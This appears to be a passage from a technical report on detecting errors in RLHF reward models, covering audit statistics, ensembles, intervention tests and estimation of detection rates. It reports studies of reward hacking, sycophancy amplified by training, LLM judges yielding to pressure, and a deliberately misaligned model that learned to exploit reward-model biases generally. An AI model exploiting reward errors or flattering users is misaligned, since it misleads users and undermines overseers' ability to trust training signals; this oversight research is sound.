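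Using several raters reduces random mistakes but doesn't remove a shared bias, and a majority vote can strengthen it. If five auditors each have a 70% chance of choosing the longer answer, their majority chooses it 84% of the time. A biased model that predicts 70% then has a mean residual of −0.14, so it appears to favour length too little.

Adjudication, in which another person settles disagreements, corrects little of the bias that auditors share. Suppose two auditors independently choose the longer answer 70% of the time. They both choose it on 49% of pairs, both choose the shorter one on 9%, and disagree on 42%. If a careful adjudicator picks the longer answer in 40% of the disputes, the final share of longer answers is 0.49 + 0.42 × 0.40 = 66%. Careful judgement on every pair would have given 40%. The adjudicator never sees the pairs on which both auditors made the same mistake, so can't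 correct them. Reviewing a random sample of the agreed pairs would at least expose the problem.

Language models offer cheap second opinions, but they are easily swayed. Wu had language models judge pairs of responses, then told them that the other response was much better and that they should reconsider. Across 13 models, the median rate of switching was 91.4%. An auditor who uses such a judge should keep the preference model's choice out of its instructions.

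A partly independent audit is still worth having. If half the audit labels carry the training raters' bias, the formula gives a mean residual of 0.15 in the opening example, instead of 0.3. Putting it two standard errors above zero takes (2 × 0.50 / 0.15)² = 44 labels from the affected prompts, which is feasible but four times the (2 × 0.49 / 0.3)² = 11 needed in a fully careful audit. With 80% of labels biased, it takes (2 × 0.48 / 0.06)² = 256. As long as the auditors' only fault is a bias they share with the training raters, any overconfidence they find in this example is real, and probably larger than it looks. Finding no overconfidence is much weaker evidence that the model is sound.

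A partly independent audit is less reliable for deciding which errors to fix first, because bias may affect some prompts more than others. Suppose the model is overconfident by 0.3 on flattering answers, and 80% of the audit labels there share the bias. On tax questions it is overconfident by 0.1, and 10% of the labels share the bias. The measured errors are 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the detector prioritizes the tax questions even though their true error is smaller. This is plausible because answers that appeal to training raters for the wrong reasons are likely to appeal to auditors too.

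The developer can check whether the auditors share the training raters' bias by having the most careful judges available relabel a random sample of the audited pairs of each kind. Suppose that, on one kind of prompt, the training raters choose the longer answer 70% of the time, the ordinary auditors 55% and the most careful judges 40%. Then s, the fraction of the training raters' bias that the auditors share, is about (0.55 − 0.40) / (0.70 − 0.40) = 0.5 for those prompts. This estimate will be too low if the most careful judges also share some of that bias.

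## Which errors will the classifier miss even when the audit labels are right?

Even with perfect audit labels, a residual-based detector will miss errors that are too rare to turn up in the audit, errors that its inputs don't reveal, and errors that become common only after the chatbot has trained on the reward. The search for a bad group can also take impossibly long in theory, but this is the least pressing problem in practice.

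### Rare errors

Suppose the preference model is badly wrong in a region that contains 0.1% of prompts. A random audit of 2,000 prompts will include two from that region on average, with a 0.999^2000 = 0.135 chance of including none. If only half the labels are used for fitting, the detector learns from one example from the region on average, and 37% of the time it has none. It takes about 24 labels to distinguish an average residual of 0.2 from noise, as calculated earlier, so a random audit would need about 24,000 prompts to collect enough from the region.

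Formal guarantees such as multiaccuracy tolerate larger errors in smaller groups. Kim and colleagues prove a bound under which guaranteeing an error rate of 10% or less in a group that makes up 0.1% of the population would require a tolerance of 0.00005, even if one of the auditor's tests matched the right answers in that group perfectly. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) measure how unfairly a classifier treats a group by multiplying the group's share of the population by the gap between the group's rate and the overall rate, so the same gap counts for less in a smaller group.

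Choosing prompts more carefully helps only up to a point. Gaikwad proves that if n prompts arrive at random, a learner can direct at most nα queries to the hard set on average, whatever rule it uses to pick them. But this limit grows with n, and skipping a prompt takes almost no effort compared with labelling it, so a developer with a large log of prompts can search it for the rare ones in the hard set.

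For example, prompts in which users propose a dangerous dose of medicine might make up 1,000 of a million logged prompts. A keyword filter selects 10,000 prompts, including 800 of those 1,000. Dangerous-dose prompts make up 8% of this pool, so labeling 300 prompts from it yields about 24 examples, which would take 24,000 labels without the filter. But the filter doesn't help find the 200 it missed. They are scattered among the 990,000 prompts it didn't select, where 2,000 more labels would find 0.4 of them on average.

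Someone also had to think of dangerous doses first. If the developer samples evenly across clusters of similar prompts, nobody has to guess the region in advance. With 200 clusters and ten labels from each, a region that fills one small cluster gets ten examples instead of two. If the region is spread thinly across many clusters, the developer gains nothing from this sampling.

The best argument for tolerating rare errors is that they affect few people, but it applies better to clumsy jokes than to dangerous dosage advice. At a million conversations a day, an error rate of 0.1% still affects 1,000 conversations daily. A clean audit also provides some reassurance if an auditor can recognise the error from a single case. Finding none in 2,000 random prompts rules out, with 95% confidence, a rate above 0.15%.

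### Errors that the inputs don't reveal

A detector gives the same output for any two contexts with the same features. Suppose two equally common kinds of prompt have identical features, and the preference model is overconfident by 0.3 on one and calibrated on the other. The best possible prediction is 0.15 for both. With a cutoff of 0.2, the detector flags neither kind and misses the overconfident one. With a cutoff of 0.1, it flags both, and half of those flags are wrong. More labels would only make the estimate of 0.15 more precise.

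Sometimes the prompt doesn't contain the necessary information. For example, the better answer may depend on whether the user is a beginner, which the question may not reveal. Kearns and colleagues allow for a similar gap, in which an auditor doesn't know that some of the audited classifier's inputs exist, such as consumer data that a credit-scoring company has bought. However, the features don't have to identify the group directly as long as some of them correlate with it, as they did for the face auditors described earlier.

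In other cases the detector has the information it needs but can't combine it. Kearns and colleagues imagine a population split evenly and independently by race and gender, and a classifier that accepts only black men and white women. The classifier rejects every black woman and every white man, but it accepts half of each race and half of each gender, so checking one attribute at a time reveals no disparity.

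A preference model could have the same flaw. It might be overconfident by 0.2 when users state an opinion on a technical question or ask neutrally about a non-technical one, and underconfident by 0.2 in the other two cases. If all four cases are equally common, a linear detector with one feature for opinions and one for technical topics predicts zero error everywhere. A decision tree that chooses one split at a time may also fail, because neither first split improves its predictions. The problem is solved if someone adds a feature for the combination.

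An x-only detector is also limited because it never sees the responses. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. As with length bias in the earlier example, an x-only detector can't find this error if the chatbot apologises equally often whatever the prompt. The paper also compared the chatbot's internal activations on eight responses that exploited the reward model with those on eight normal ones, and found clear differences. The sample is very small, but it suggests that activations could be a useful input for a detector that runs after the chatbot has responded.

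A developer can estimate how much variation an x-only detector misses. The earlier test with two pairs per prompt measures the variance of the true mean residual between prompts, which was 0.0144 in the flattery example. If the detector's predictions are right on average at every level but have a variance of only 0.005, the remaining 0.0094 is real variation that it misses. Better features or a better fitting method might recover some of it.

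### Is the search itself too hard?

Fifty yes-or-no features define 2^50, or about 10^15, groups of the form "all of these features are present". Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's deviation by the group's size, so the number of labels needed to estimate all the deviations grows only in proportion to the number of features. But checking the groups one by one would take far too long, so the auditor needs a shortcut.

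Kearns and colleagues show that finding such a shortcut is equivalent to the well-known problem of *weak agnostic learning*. The learner gets labelled examples and a class of rules, none of which has to be perfect. If some rule in the class predicts the labels better than chance by a set margin, the learner must find one that also beats chance, though perhaps by a smaller margin.

Suppose a classifier accepts half of all cases but 80% of a group that makes up a fifth of the population. It must then accept 42.5% of everyone else. The rule "accepted if in the group, rejected otherwise" predicts its decisions correctly 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.575 = 62% of the time, so finding the group gives a rule that beats chance. Conversely, a rule can beat chance here only if it separates cases with different acceptance rates, so finding such a rule also identifies a group whose acceptance rate differs from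 everyone else's.

Weak agnostic learning is intractable in the worst case, even for simple classes such as the groups above or those with a linear cutoff. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can do it in polynomial time on every dataset, meaning that the worst-case time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. Auditing is therefore intractable in the worst case too. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) adds that even determining whether a mistreated group exists, without identifying it, is hard.

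These theorems are about acceptance rates and false positive rates, but the search is no easier with residuals. If a preference model gives both responses 50% on every pair, and the auditor treats the first response as the model's choice, each residual is +0.5 or −0.5. Finding a group with a large average residual then amounts to predicting the labels better than chance.

We can infer little about a particular dataset from the worst case. The equivalence applies separately to each distribution of data, so if logistic regression or a neural network can find a rule that beats chance on the auditor's data, the auditor can use the same method to find a group. Such methods often succeed on problems that are intractable in theory. Kearns and colleagues used simple regressions to audit classifiers on a dataset about crime in different communities, with groups defined by linear cutoffs on 18 attributes,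 and report that the method worked well. But their search was a heuristic, so it could not prove that no worse group remained. *Distribution-Specific Auditing* shows that a clean audit can provide a guarantee if the data pass tests for certain well-behaved distributions, though real prompts may not pass them.

With a small audit, the developer will run out of labels long before running out of computing time. Fifty features define 20,875 groups that require one, two or three features, and a computer can check them all quickly. But the largest of 20,875 independent averages will be about four standard errors above zero by chance. Kearns and colleagues also point out that if auditors may define groups after the fact, any imperfect classifier mistreats the group of cases it got wrong. A search of every possible group would always find that one, and the developer would learn nothing from it about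 new cases.

### When the chatbot trains on the reward

An audit measures errors on the responses that the chatbot writes at the time, but training on the reward changes those responses. Gaikwad analyses a related change, in which optimisation makes some contexts more common. The preference model's score for a context is ŝ(x), and λ is the strength of optimisation. The tilted distribution q_λ multiplies each context's original probability by e^(λŝ(x)), then rescales the results to sum to one. If H is the hard set and q_λ(H) is its share of contexts, then

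d/dλ log q_λ(H) = Cov(H, ŝ) / q_λ(H).

In the covariance, H is 1 for hard contexts and 0 for others, and the contexts come from q_λ. The right-hand side equals the average score in the hard set minus the average score overall, so as λ increases, the hard set's share grows at a relative rate equal to that difference. If the hard set starts with 5% of contexts, and every hard context scores 1 and every other context scores 0, its share rises to 13% at λ = 1 and 51% at λ = 3.

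The identity is correct, but Gaikwad's further claim, that the covariance is positive whenever the score inherits the bias in the feedback, doesn't follow. The feedback could be biased on contexts with low scores, and optimisation would then shrink the hard set. A developer would therefore have to measure the covariance.

More importantly, language model training usually keeps the prompts fixed and changes the responses. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the corresponding result for responses. When optimisation is weak, the change in how often a chatbot shows a behaviour on a prompt is approximately 1/β times the covariance between the behaviour and the reward, measured on the starting policy's responses.

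For example, suppose a user states a mistaken belief, the starting policy agrees with it 20% of the time, and the reward model scores agreeing responses one point higher than correcting ones. At λ = 1, the policy agrees 0.2e / (0.2e + 0.8) = 40% of the time, and at λ = 4, it agrees 93% of the time. The prompt doesn't change, so an x-only detector gives the same output each time.

A repeat audit can also be misleading here. When a pair has one agreeing and one correcting response, the reward model gives the agreeing one a 73% chance of winning. If careful judges choose it only 43% of the time, the residual averages 0.3 on these pairs. If the model is calibrated on all other pairs, the mean residual across all pairs then depends on how often one response agrees and the other corrects.

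| | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of responses that agree with the user | 20% | 40% | 93% |
| Mean residual, both responses from the current policy | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Mean residual, one current and one original response | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

By λ = 4, the chatbot agrees so often that the judges rarely have a correction to choose among its own responses, so the measured error falls as the behaviour gets worse. Pairing each new response with one from the starting policy avoids this.

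An unchanged flag can still be useful if it marks the prompts where training will do harm. Shapira and colleagues tested whether such prompts can be identified in advance. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken suggestion or a challenge to the first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that gave the correct answer, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the responses that agreed with the user scored higher on average.

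They then had a chatbot generate several responses and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of responses increased, the chosen one agreed with the user more often on those prompts and less often on the others. They had sorted the prompts using a different model's responses, so the tendency wasn't specific to one chatbot. This is encouraging for x-only detectors, although the study sorted prompts by scoring 128 responses to each and did not train a classifier to recognise the prompts from their text.

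Averages can be misleading under strong optimisation, because a few responses with very high scores may come to dominate. The earlier example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* has three responses. Two have a 49% chance each and are acceptable 90% and 60% of the time. The third has a 2% chance and is acceptable only 40% of the time, but it gets the highest reward. Only about 4% of random pairs would include the third response, so an audit would rarely expose the error. If its reward were one point higher than the others', it would make up 53% of responses at λ = 4, and the overall rate of acceptable responses would fall from 74% to 57%.

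### How often does optimisation expose new errors?

In *over-optimisation*, the reward keeps rising but true quality falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, measured this with a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much additional preference data helps. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then picked the response with the highest reward from up to 8,192 candidates on new prompts. The greatest improvement in gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, although the logarithm alone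 fitted almost as well.

In the theory, the distance the policy can safely move grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ignoring constants, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would double that distance but multiply the possible gain by only √2, or about 1.4. Collecting more ordinary labels is therefore a slow way to make a reward model safe to optimise. The experiment selected among one policy's responses instead of training a new policy, and it didn't use human judges.

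*Better Call Reward* (2026) found a much more severe decline in a model trained for legal reasoning. The reward rose and responses became longer, with more citations and legal jargon, but accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points. The model got 141 examples wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only four of its earlier errors. Most of the early damage happened while the model was still very close to its starting point by the usual measure. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, accuracy on a set of 84 examples fell from 50% to 33%. A developer who waited for a large drift before repeating an audit could have missed this drop.

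*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) provides good evidence that a calibrated reward can stay calibrated as the responses change, but only for questions with checkable answers. It trained a small language model on questions with known answers, using as the reward a judge's estimate, made without the answer key, of the probability that each answer was correct. Across 25,600 responses per run, the average reward never exceeded the true accuracy, and the gap between them stayed flat. The judge's probabilities were off by about 7 percentage points on average, compared with 14 for a standard judge built on the same model.

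Whether an error does harm depends on which responses it favours. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so picking the highest score can't cause a systematic decline. The residuals don't change either, because they depend only on score differences. Doubling every score also preserves the ranking, but it turns a correct prediction of 73% into 88%, which produces a residual of 0.15. A detector could flag this harmless error on every prompt while missing an error on a rare response that training is about to make common.

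A model trained to exploit some reward model biases can go on to exploit others. In Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately made a model misaligned. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, such as favoring recipes with chocolate even when it doesn't belong. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, and it began to exploit the other five as well. It also exploited new biases described in its prompt. For example, it added unnecessary blocks of code after reading a news article that claimed reward models favor them.

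An audit limited to the behaviours that training had rewarded would have missed those five biases. The experiment shows that a model can learn to exploit reward model errors in general, if it has information about them. The researchers invented the biases and trained the model to exploit most of them, so we can't conclude that ordinary training produces such a model.

### Repeating the audit

The obvious remedy is to audit again on the current policy's responses. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why a larger first audit can't replace this. When a reward model can't represent human preferences perfectly, training finds the best fit to the first policy's responses. Once the policy changes, that fit is generally no longer the best one, even with unlimited data from the first policy. A detector fitted to the first policy's responses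 has the same weakness.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested a similar remedy for reward models. In each of four rounds, they generated new responses with the current policy, collected preferences on 1,000 prompts, and retrained the reward model and the policy. Over-optimisation tended to decrease each round, especially when the reward model trained on preferences from all rounds so far. For most methods, improvements shrank after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. The models were small (the policy had at most 410 million parameters), and a larger reward model supplied the labels.

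Careful human labels would make this expensive. If each label takes ten minutes, an audit of 2,000 pairs takes 333 hours, and four audits take more than 1,300. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) offers a cheaper approach, which adapts the reward model to the current policy's responses during training, and reports better results than with a fixed reward model. But adaptation doesn't show whether people like a new kind of response, so it can't replace audit labels.

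A developer can save money by repeating most audits only on the flagged prompts. With 200 labels in each audit and a standard deviation of 0.45, the difference between two audits has a standard error of about 0.045, so a rise of 0.09 in the mean residual would be noticeable. In the example above, comparing new responses with original ones produces a rise of 0.13. If only 5% of all prompts had this problem, the rise across a random sample would be less than 0.01, which is too small to detect with 200 labels. But audits of flagged prompts can't expose a new problem elsewhere, so the developer still needs an occasional random audit of all prompts.

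## What could other kinds of detector catch instead?

Gaikwad's two alternatives can flag possible errors without careful audit labels. A disagreement-based detector compares two models, so it misses any error they share. An intervention-based detector changes part of a comparison and measures the effect, so it misses any error that the change doesn't affect. Nearly all published interventions test the preference model, whereas Gaikwad wanted to test the labelling process.

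| Detector | Signal | New labels needed | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual-based | Model's prediction against audit labels | Careful labels on a sample | Errors the auditors share |
| Disagreement-based | One model's prediction against another's | None | Errors the models share |
| Intervention on the model | Change in prediction when the text changes | None, if people's preference should stay the same | Errors the change doesn't affect |
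| Intervention on the raters | Change in ordinary labels when the text changes | Ordinary labels on altered text | Biases nobody thought to test |

### Disagreement between models

Gaikwad suggests training the two preference models on "disjoint views". The paper doesn't define a view, and the definition determines what the detector finds.

If the developer splits the training comparisons at random, both models learn the same annotators' biases and differ mainly where data are scarce. Comparing them would expose errors on the rare tax questions in the earlier example, but not a taste for flattery that all the annotators share. Splitting by annotator is more informative. If one model learns from the beginners in the earlier example and the other from the experts, their predictions differ by 0.3, and the detector flags the prompts where they differ.

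Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derive how much disagreement can reveal. They treat each model's error as a shared part plus a part of its own. For J models,

average disagreement = (J − 1)/J × own variance,

error variance of the average score = shared variance + own variance / J.

A group of models that disagree more can have a more accurate average score. Suppose two groups each contain five models, and every model has a total error variance of 1. In the first group, 0.9 of that variance is shared, so the average disagreement is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and the averaged score has an error variance of 0.9 + 0.02 = 0.92. In the second group, only 0.1 is shared, so the disagreement is nine times as large, at 0.72, but the averaged score has an error variance of only 0.28.

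Adding models to the first group barely helps. By the paper's formula, five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.9) = 1.09 independent models, and adding more never raises this above 1.11.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If five models all give longer answers an extra point, longer answers may be one point better, or all five models may have the same bias. The scores are identical either way, so only outside evidence, such as an audit label or a factual check, can distinguish the two cases.

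Developers still use ensembles more than any other method to measure a reward model's uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ* (2026). Some ensembles take very little compute. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) put ten scoring layers on one frozen language model, with 20,480 trainable parameters in total. But all ten layers use the same representation of the text, so none of them can use information it leaves out. Afrin and Shihab cite work by Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that differences introduced before reward model training help more than differences introduced during it, but that all members still share some errors. They also cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, in which choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement was no better than choosing at random. In their own audit, with five models from three families, Afrin and Shihab found that disagreement was of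 limited use as a warning when a generator searched harder for high scores.

*Wrong Together* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a different kind of ensemble, made up of language models that simulate human users. When these models estimated differences, their disagreement identified invalid estimates with an AUROC of 0.87. But repeated samples from the same model did just as well (0.88), and 58% of the error variance was shared across models.

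The study also sent the fifth of estimates with the most disagreement to people. Among estimates with a clear verdict, 63.7% were invalid overall, compared with 54.8% of those not sent to people. If clear verdicts were equally common among flagged and unflagged estimates, about 19.9 of the 20 flagged in every 100 were invalid (63.7 − 0.8 × 54.8 = 19.9). The flags were therefore rarely wrong, but more than half of the unflagged estimates with a clear verdict were also invalid.

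### A reward model against the policy it will train

A developer can look for disagreement without a second reward model. *Targeting Misalignment* (Liu, Khajavi and colleagues, 2025) compared a reward model with the policy it was about to train. The best policy for a given reward gives high-scoring responses a higher probability, so the starting policy's probabilities can serve as a second set of scores.

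For each prompt, the method samples several responses from the policy (eight in the main experiments) and measures how closely the policy's ranking of them agrees with the reward model's. It also converts each response's reward and log-probability to standard deviations from that prompt's average. The absolute difference between the two is the response's conflict score. If the rankings agree poorly and the average conflict score is high, the prompt and all its responses go to human judges. The developer then retrains the reward model and the policy.

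The experiments used a policy and a reward model with different gaps in their training data. For safety, the team trained a 6.9-billion-parameter policy on seven categories of harm and a 1-billion-parameter reward model on eight, with one category in common. For helpfulness, each model trained on a different 30% of HH-RLHF, with some overlap. GPT-4o or a stronger reward model replaced the human judges.

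With GPT-4o as the judge and the strictest threshold, the results were:

| Labels added | Safety score (lower is better) | Helpfulness score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.92 | −2.32 |
| Random pairs | −1.46 | 1.06 |
| High-conflict pairs | −3.53 | 3.31 |

The random and high-conflict rows used the same number of pairs, so comparing them is a fair test of the selection method, which RLTHF did not have. The result is good evidence that selecting pairs by conflict with the policy can yield useful comparisons, at least when the two models have different gaps in their knowledge.

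Liu and colleagues also credit better targeting for the better results from stricter thresholds, which select fewer pairs. This claim is weaker, because results with random selection also improved as the number of pairs fell, and better targeting can't explain that. Random selection went from 2.04 to −1.46 on safety and from 0.24 to 1.06 on helpfulness.

The method treats agreement between the starting policy and the reward model as low risk because it assumes the policy is generally trustworthy. If the policy already flatters users and the reward model rewards it for doing so, the method finds no conflict. A conflict also doesn't show which model is wrong, and in some of the paper's examples the reward model correctly overrode the policy.

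The conflict score is also sensitive to length, because the formula as written uses the log-probability of the whole response, which falls with every extra word. Suppose four responses have 50, 100, 150 and 200 words, their log-probabilities are −50, −100, −150 and −200, and the reward model scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4. Ranking the responses by log-probability then gives the opposite order to ranking them by reward, and the average conflict score is 1.79, above the strictest threshold in the experiments, 1.6. The method would flag this prompt even if the longer answers were better.

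### Changing the text and measuring the score

Interventions on a reward model can reveal errors without relying on noisy human labels. If adding a random username to a prompt doesn't affect which answer people prefer, then q, the true probability that they prefer the better answer, stays the same. If the model's prediction of that probability falls from 80% to 65%, at least one of the two predictions must be wrong by 7.5 percentage points or more, whatever q is.

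In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a statistical test. They made ten kinds of change, five to prompts (such as typing errors or an irrelevant link) and five to responses (such as synonyms, translation or extra length). For each comparison, they recorded how much the model's confidence in the preferred response fell. The effect size is the average fall divided by the standard deviation of the falls, so an average fall of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.20 gives 0.25. To test whether the result could be due to chance, they randomly flipped the signs of the falls many times and counted how often the result was at least as large as the real one. They also corrected for running many tests.

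On chat questions, 22 of 26 reward models performed significantly worse after at least one kind of change. Translation affected 22 models and synonyms 20, but extra length affected only four. According to the paper's text, 21 models failed on both prompt and response changes, but in its results table, 15 performed significantly worse on both.

Some of these falls may not be errors, because people's preference between two answers may also weaken when the answers are translated into a language the user didn't write in. The length result doesn't show that most of the models are free of length bias. The test, as the paper defines it, alters both responses, so an equal bonus for each longer version cancels out.

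The vulnerabilities mattered in training. Zang and colleagues trained policies with the five least and five most vulnerable reward models, with and without such changes in the training data. The changes harmed the policy more when the reward model was more vulnerable (rank correlation of −0.88). The correlation comes from only ten models, and choosing them from the two extremes tends to strengthen it.

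Zang and colleagues chose their changes in advance, but Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, used the reward model to search for its own errors. To find good answers with low scores, they started with a policy trained to give preferred answers. At each step, they took the policy's most likely next words and chose one that lowered the reward while keeping the text fluent. To find bad answers with high scores, they used a policy trained on flipped preferences and chose words that raised the reward. An altered good answer counted as a failure if it scored below the original bad answer, and an altered bad answer counted as one if it scored above the original good answer.

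On two datasets, this search found more failures among good answers than random edits or edits to named attributes did, and it did about as well on bad answers. The team then added corrected examples to the training data, based on the 5% of pairs where the reward model agreed most strongly with the labels. A residual-based detector working from the training labels would rank those pairs last. Retraining generally made the model more resistant to padding, repetition and misspelling, though not to capital letters. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other.

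The search treats the first policy's answers as good because that policy learned from the preference labels. It can therefore find where the reward model departs from the annotators' preferences, but not where those preferences are wrong.

Neither method explains which behaviours a reward model scores highly. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose explanations, such as that the reward model gives higher scores to step-by-step answers. Another language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring of two responses and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if these edits raise the first response's score and lower the second's. They trained the explainer to favour explanations that passed.

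For one reward model, 48% of the best explainer's proposals passed in both directions, compared with 36% for GPT-4o. About half of the trained explainer's proposals were therefore wrong or unconfirmed. From 50 pairs scored by another reward model, the team identified six possible biases, including padding, polished language and repeating the user's details.

He and colleagues then added these features to rejected responses and retrained the reward model to keep preferring the better responses. Its score on a test of exploitable biases rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. But retraining on the same amount of general preference data raised it to 76.2%, so targeting the discovered biases accounts for only about 2.5 of the 8.5 points.

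Interventions can also supply training examples for a classifier. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) made changes that reversed a reward model's choice without changing the meaning, then trained a small network to recognise the altered pairs from the model's internal activations. This network is closer to a detector in Gaikwad's sense, but it learns to recognise deliberate manipulation and needs both responses as input.

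### Testing the raters

All these interventions test the preference model. Gaikwad's version would collect extra labels to check whether "the label channel departs from a symmetric model". In the paper's theory, annotators split evenly on ordinary contexts and lean one way on hard ones, so a departure from 50% would indicate a hard context.

That rule would fail on real feedback, because good annotators should depart from an even split whenever one answer is better. A developer can instead construct comparisons where an even split is correct. For example, raters could compare an answer with a copy that has extra sentences but no extra content. A consistent preference for the padded copy would then show that the raters are biased, and ordinary raters' labels could reveal it. If they chose the padded copy 60% of the time, it would take about (2 × 0.5 / 0.1)² = 100 labels to get a result two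 standard errors from an even split. At 55%, it would take 400.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* came close to this design, but it used people's choices as the standard for judging reward models.

### A length bias that all raters share

In the earlier example, the training raters choose the longer answer 70% of the time on some kind of prompt, while careful judges would choose it 40% of the time. The reward model has learned to predict 70%. The raters' bias multiplies the odds of choosing the longer answer by (0.7/0.3) / (0.4/0.6) = 3.5. If the same bias applies to a padded copy of an answer, the raters should choose the copy over the original 3.5 / 4.5 = 78% of the time, and the reward model should predict the same rate.

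| Test | Result | Flag? |
|---|---|---|
| Residuals from careful audit labels | 70% against 40% | Yes |
| Residuals from the same raters' labels | 70% against 70% | No |
| Two reward models trained on these raters | 70% against 70% | No |
| Reward model against starting policy | Reward rises with length, log-probability falls | Probably, but also when longer answers are better |
| Lengthening both responses | No change if both gain equally | No |
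| Padding one response and scoring it | Model favours the padded copy 78% of the time | Yes |
| Padding one response and asking the raters | Raters favour the padded copy 78% of the time | Yes |

Only the last test shows directly that the raters are biased. It would take about (2 × 0.42 / 0.28)² = 9 labels from ordinary raters on these prompts, compared with 11 careful labels for the residuals. But someone has to suspect that length biases the raters and know which prompts to try. A developer with access to careful judges could use a residual-based detector to find suspicious prompts, then ask the original raters about padded copies to learn whether the error came from the raters.

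## How would the true and false positive rates be estimated?

To estimate both rates, a developer has to draw random samples of the flagged and unflagged contexts, find out which belong to the target set, and scale the results to all contexts. Most of the difficulty is in the unflagged sample, where errors are rare and each one sampled represents hundreds of others. Gaikwad doesn't explain how to estimate the rates, but researchers in medical testing and document search have faced the same problem for decades, and their methods apply here.

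### What counts as a correct flag

A flag is correct if the context is in the target set. For the model-error set, that depends on q, which one label per context doesn't reveal. Suppose the preference model is 80% confident in every context. If judges agree with it 80% of the time in each context, it makes no errors. If they always agree with it in 80% of contexts and never in the other 20%, it is badly wrong in that 20%. An auditor who collects one label per context sees 80% agreement in both cases.

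Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proved that if contexts never repeat and the auditor makes no assumptions about how q varies, no method can guarantee narrow confidence intervals for q, however large the sample. For example, if q is 0.8 everywhere, Barber's formula implies that valid 95% intervals must be at least 0.875 wide on average, which is nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) shows that narrow intervals become possible when the sample is large enough to contain repeats, which takes roughly the square root of the number of distinct contexts. With a million equally common prompts, that means well over 1,000 draws.

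An auditor can create repeats by collecting many labels for one context. To tell a calibrated context (p = q = 0.8) from one where q is 0.6, with a two-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the auditor needs

(1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.8 − 0.6)² = 36 labels.

If the two values are swapped, so that the test starts by assuming q is 0.6, the answer is 42. For an x-only detector, the labels should cover many pairs of responses, because q is an average over pairs. With a tolerance of 0.1, a context where q is exactly 0.7 is on the boundary, and no fixed number of labels guarantees a clear verdict for contexts near it.

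Pooling similar contexts needs less data per context, but it only works if they share the same q. A mean residual of 0.15 across a pool could come from an error of 0.3 in half of the contexts and none in the rest, or from an error of 0.15 in every context. For the same reason, pooling all the flagged contexts doesn't show what share of the flags are correct.

The rates are much easier to estimate when answers can be checked, because one careful check shows which response in a pair is right. On the hard set, the auditor instead has to compare two unknown shares, one from ordinary labels and one from careful labels. By the usual formula, telling a share of 0.6 from one of 0.8 takes about 82 labels of each kind per context.

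### From two samples to two rates

Suppose a detector flags 8,000 of 100,000 contexts. The developer picks 400 flagged and 400 unflagged contexts at random and has people *adjudicate* them, or decide whether each one is in the target set. For now, assume these verdicts are always right.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contexts | 8,000 | 92,000 | 100,000 |
| Adjudicated | 400 | 400 | 800 |
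| Found in the target set | 200 | 8 | 208 |
| Estimated number in the target set | 4,000 | 1,840 | 5,840 |

Calculating τ and φ from the adjudicated contexts alone overestimates both, because the developer adjudicated one flagged context in 20 but only one unflagged context in 230. The results are τ = 200/208 = 0.96 and φ = 200/592 = 0.34, which wrongly suggest that the detector catches nearly every error and raises many false alarms.

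The last row of the table corrects for this. Half of the flagged sample was in the target set, which suggests 4,000 of the 8,000 flagged contexts. The rate in the unflagged sample was 2%, which suggests 1,840 of the 92,000. Then

τ = 4,000 / 5,840 = 0.685,

φ = 4,000 / (100,000 − 5,840) = 0.042,

α = 5,840 / 100,000 = 0.058.

The detector misses almost a third of the target set but rarely flags anything outside that set. Precision is 50% with or without the correction, because it depends only on the flagged contexts.

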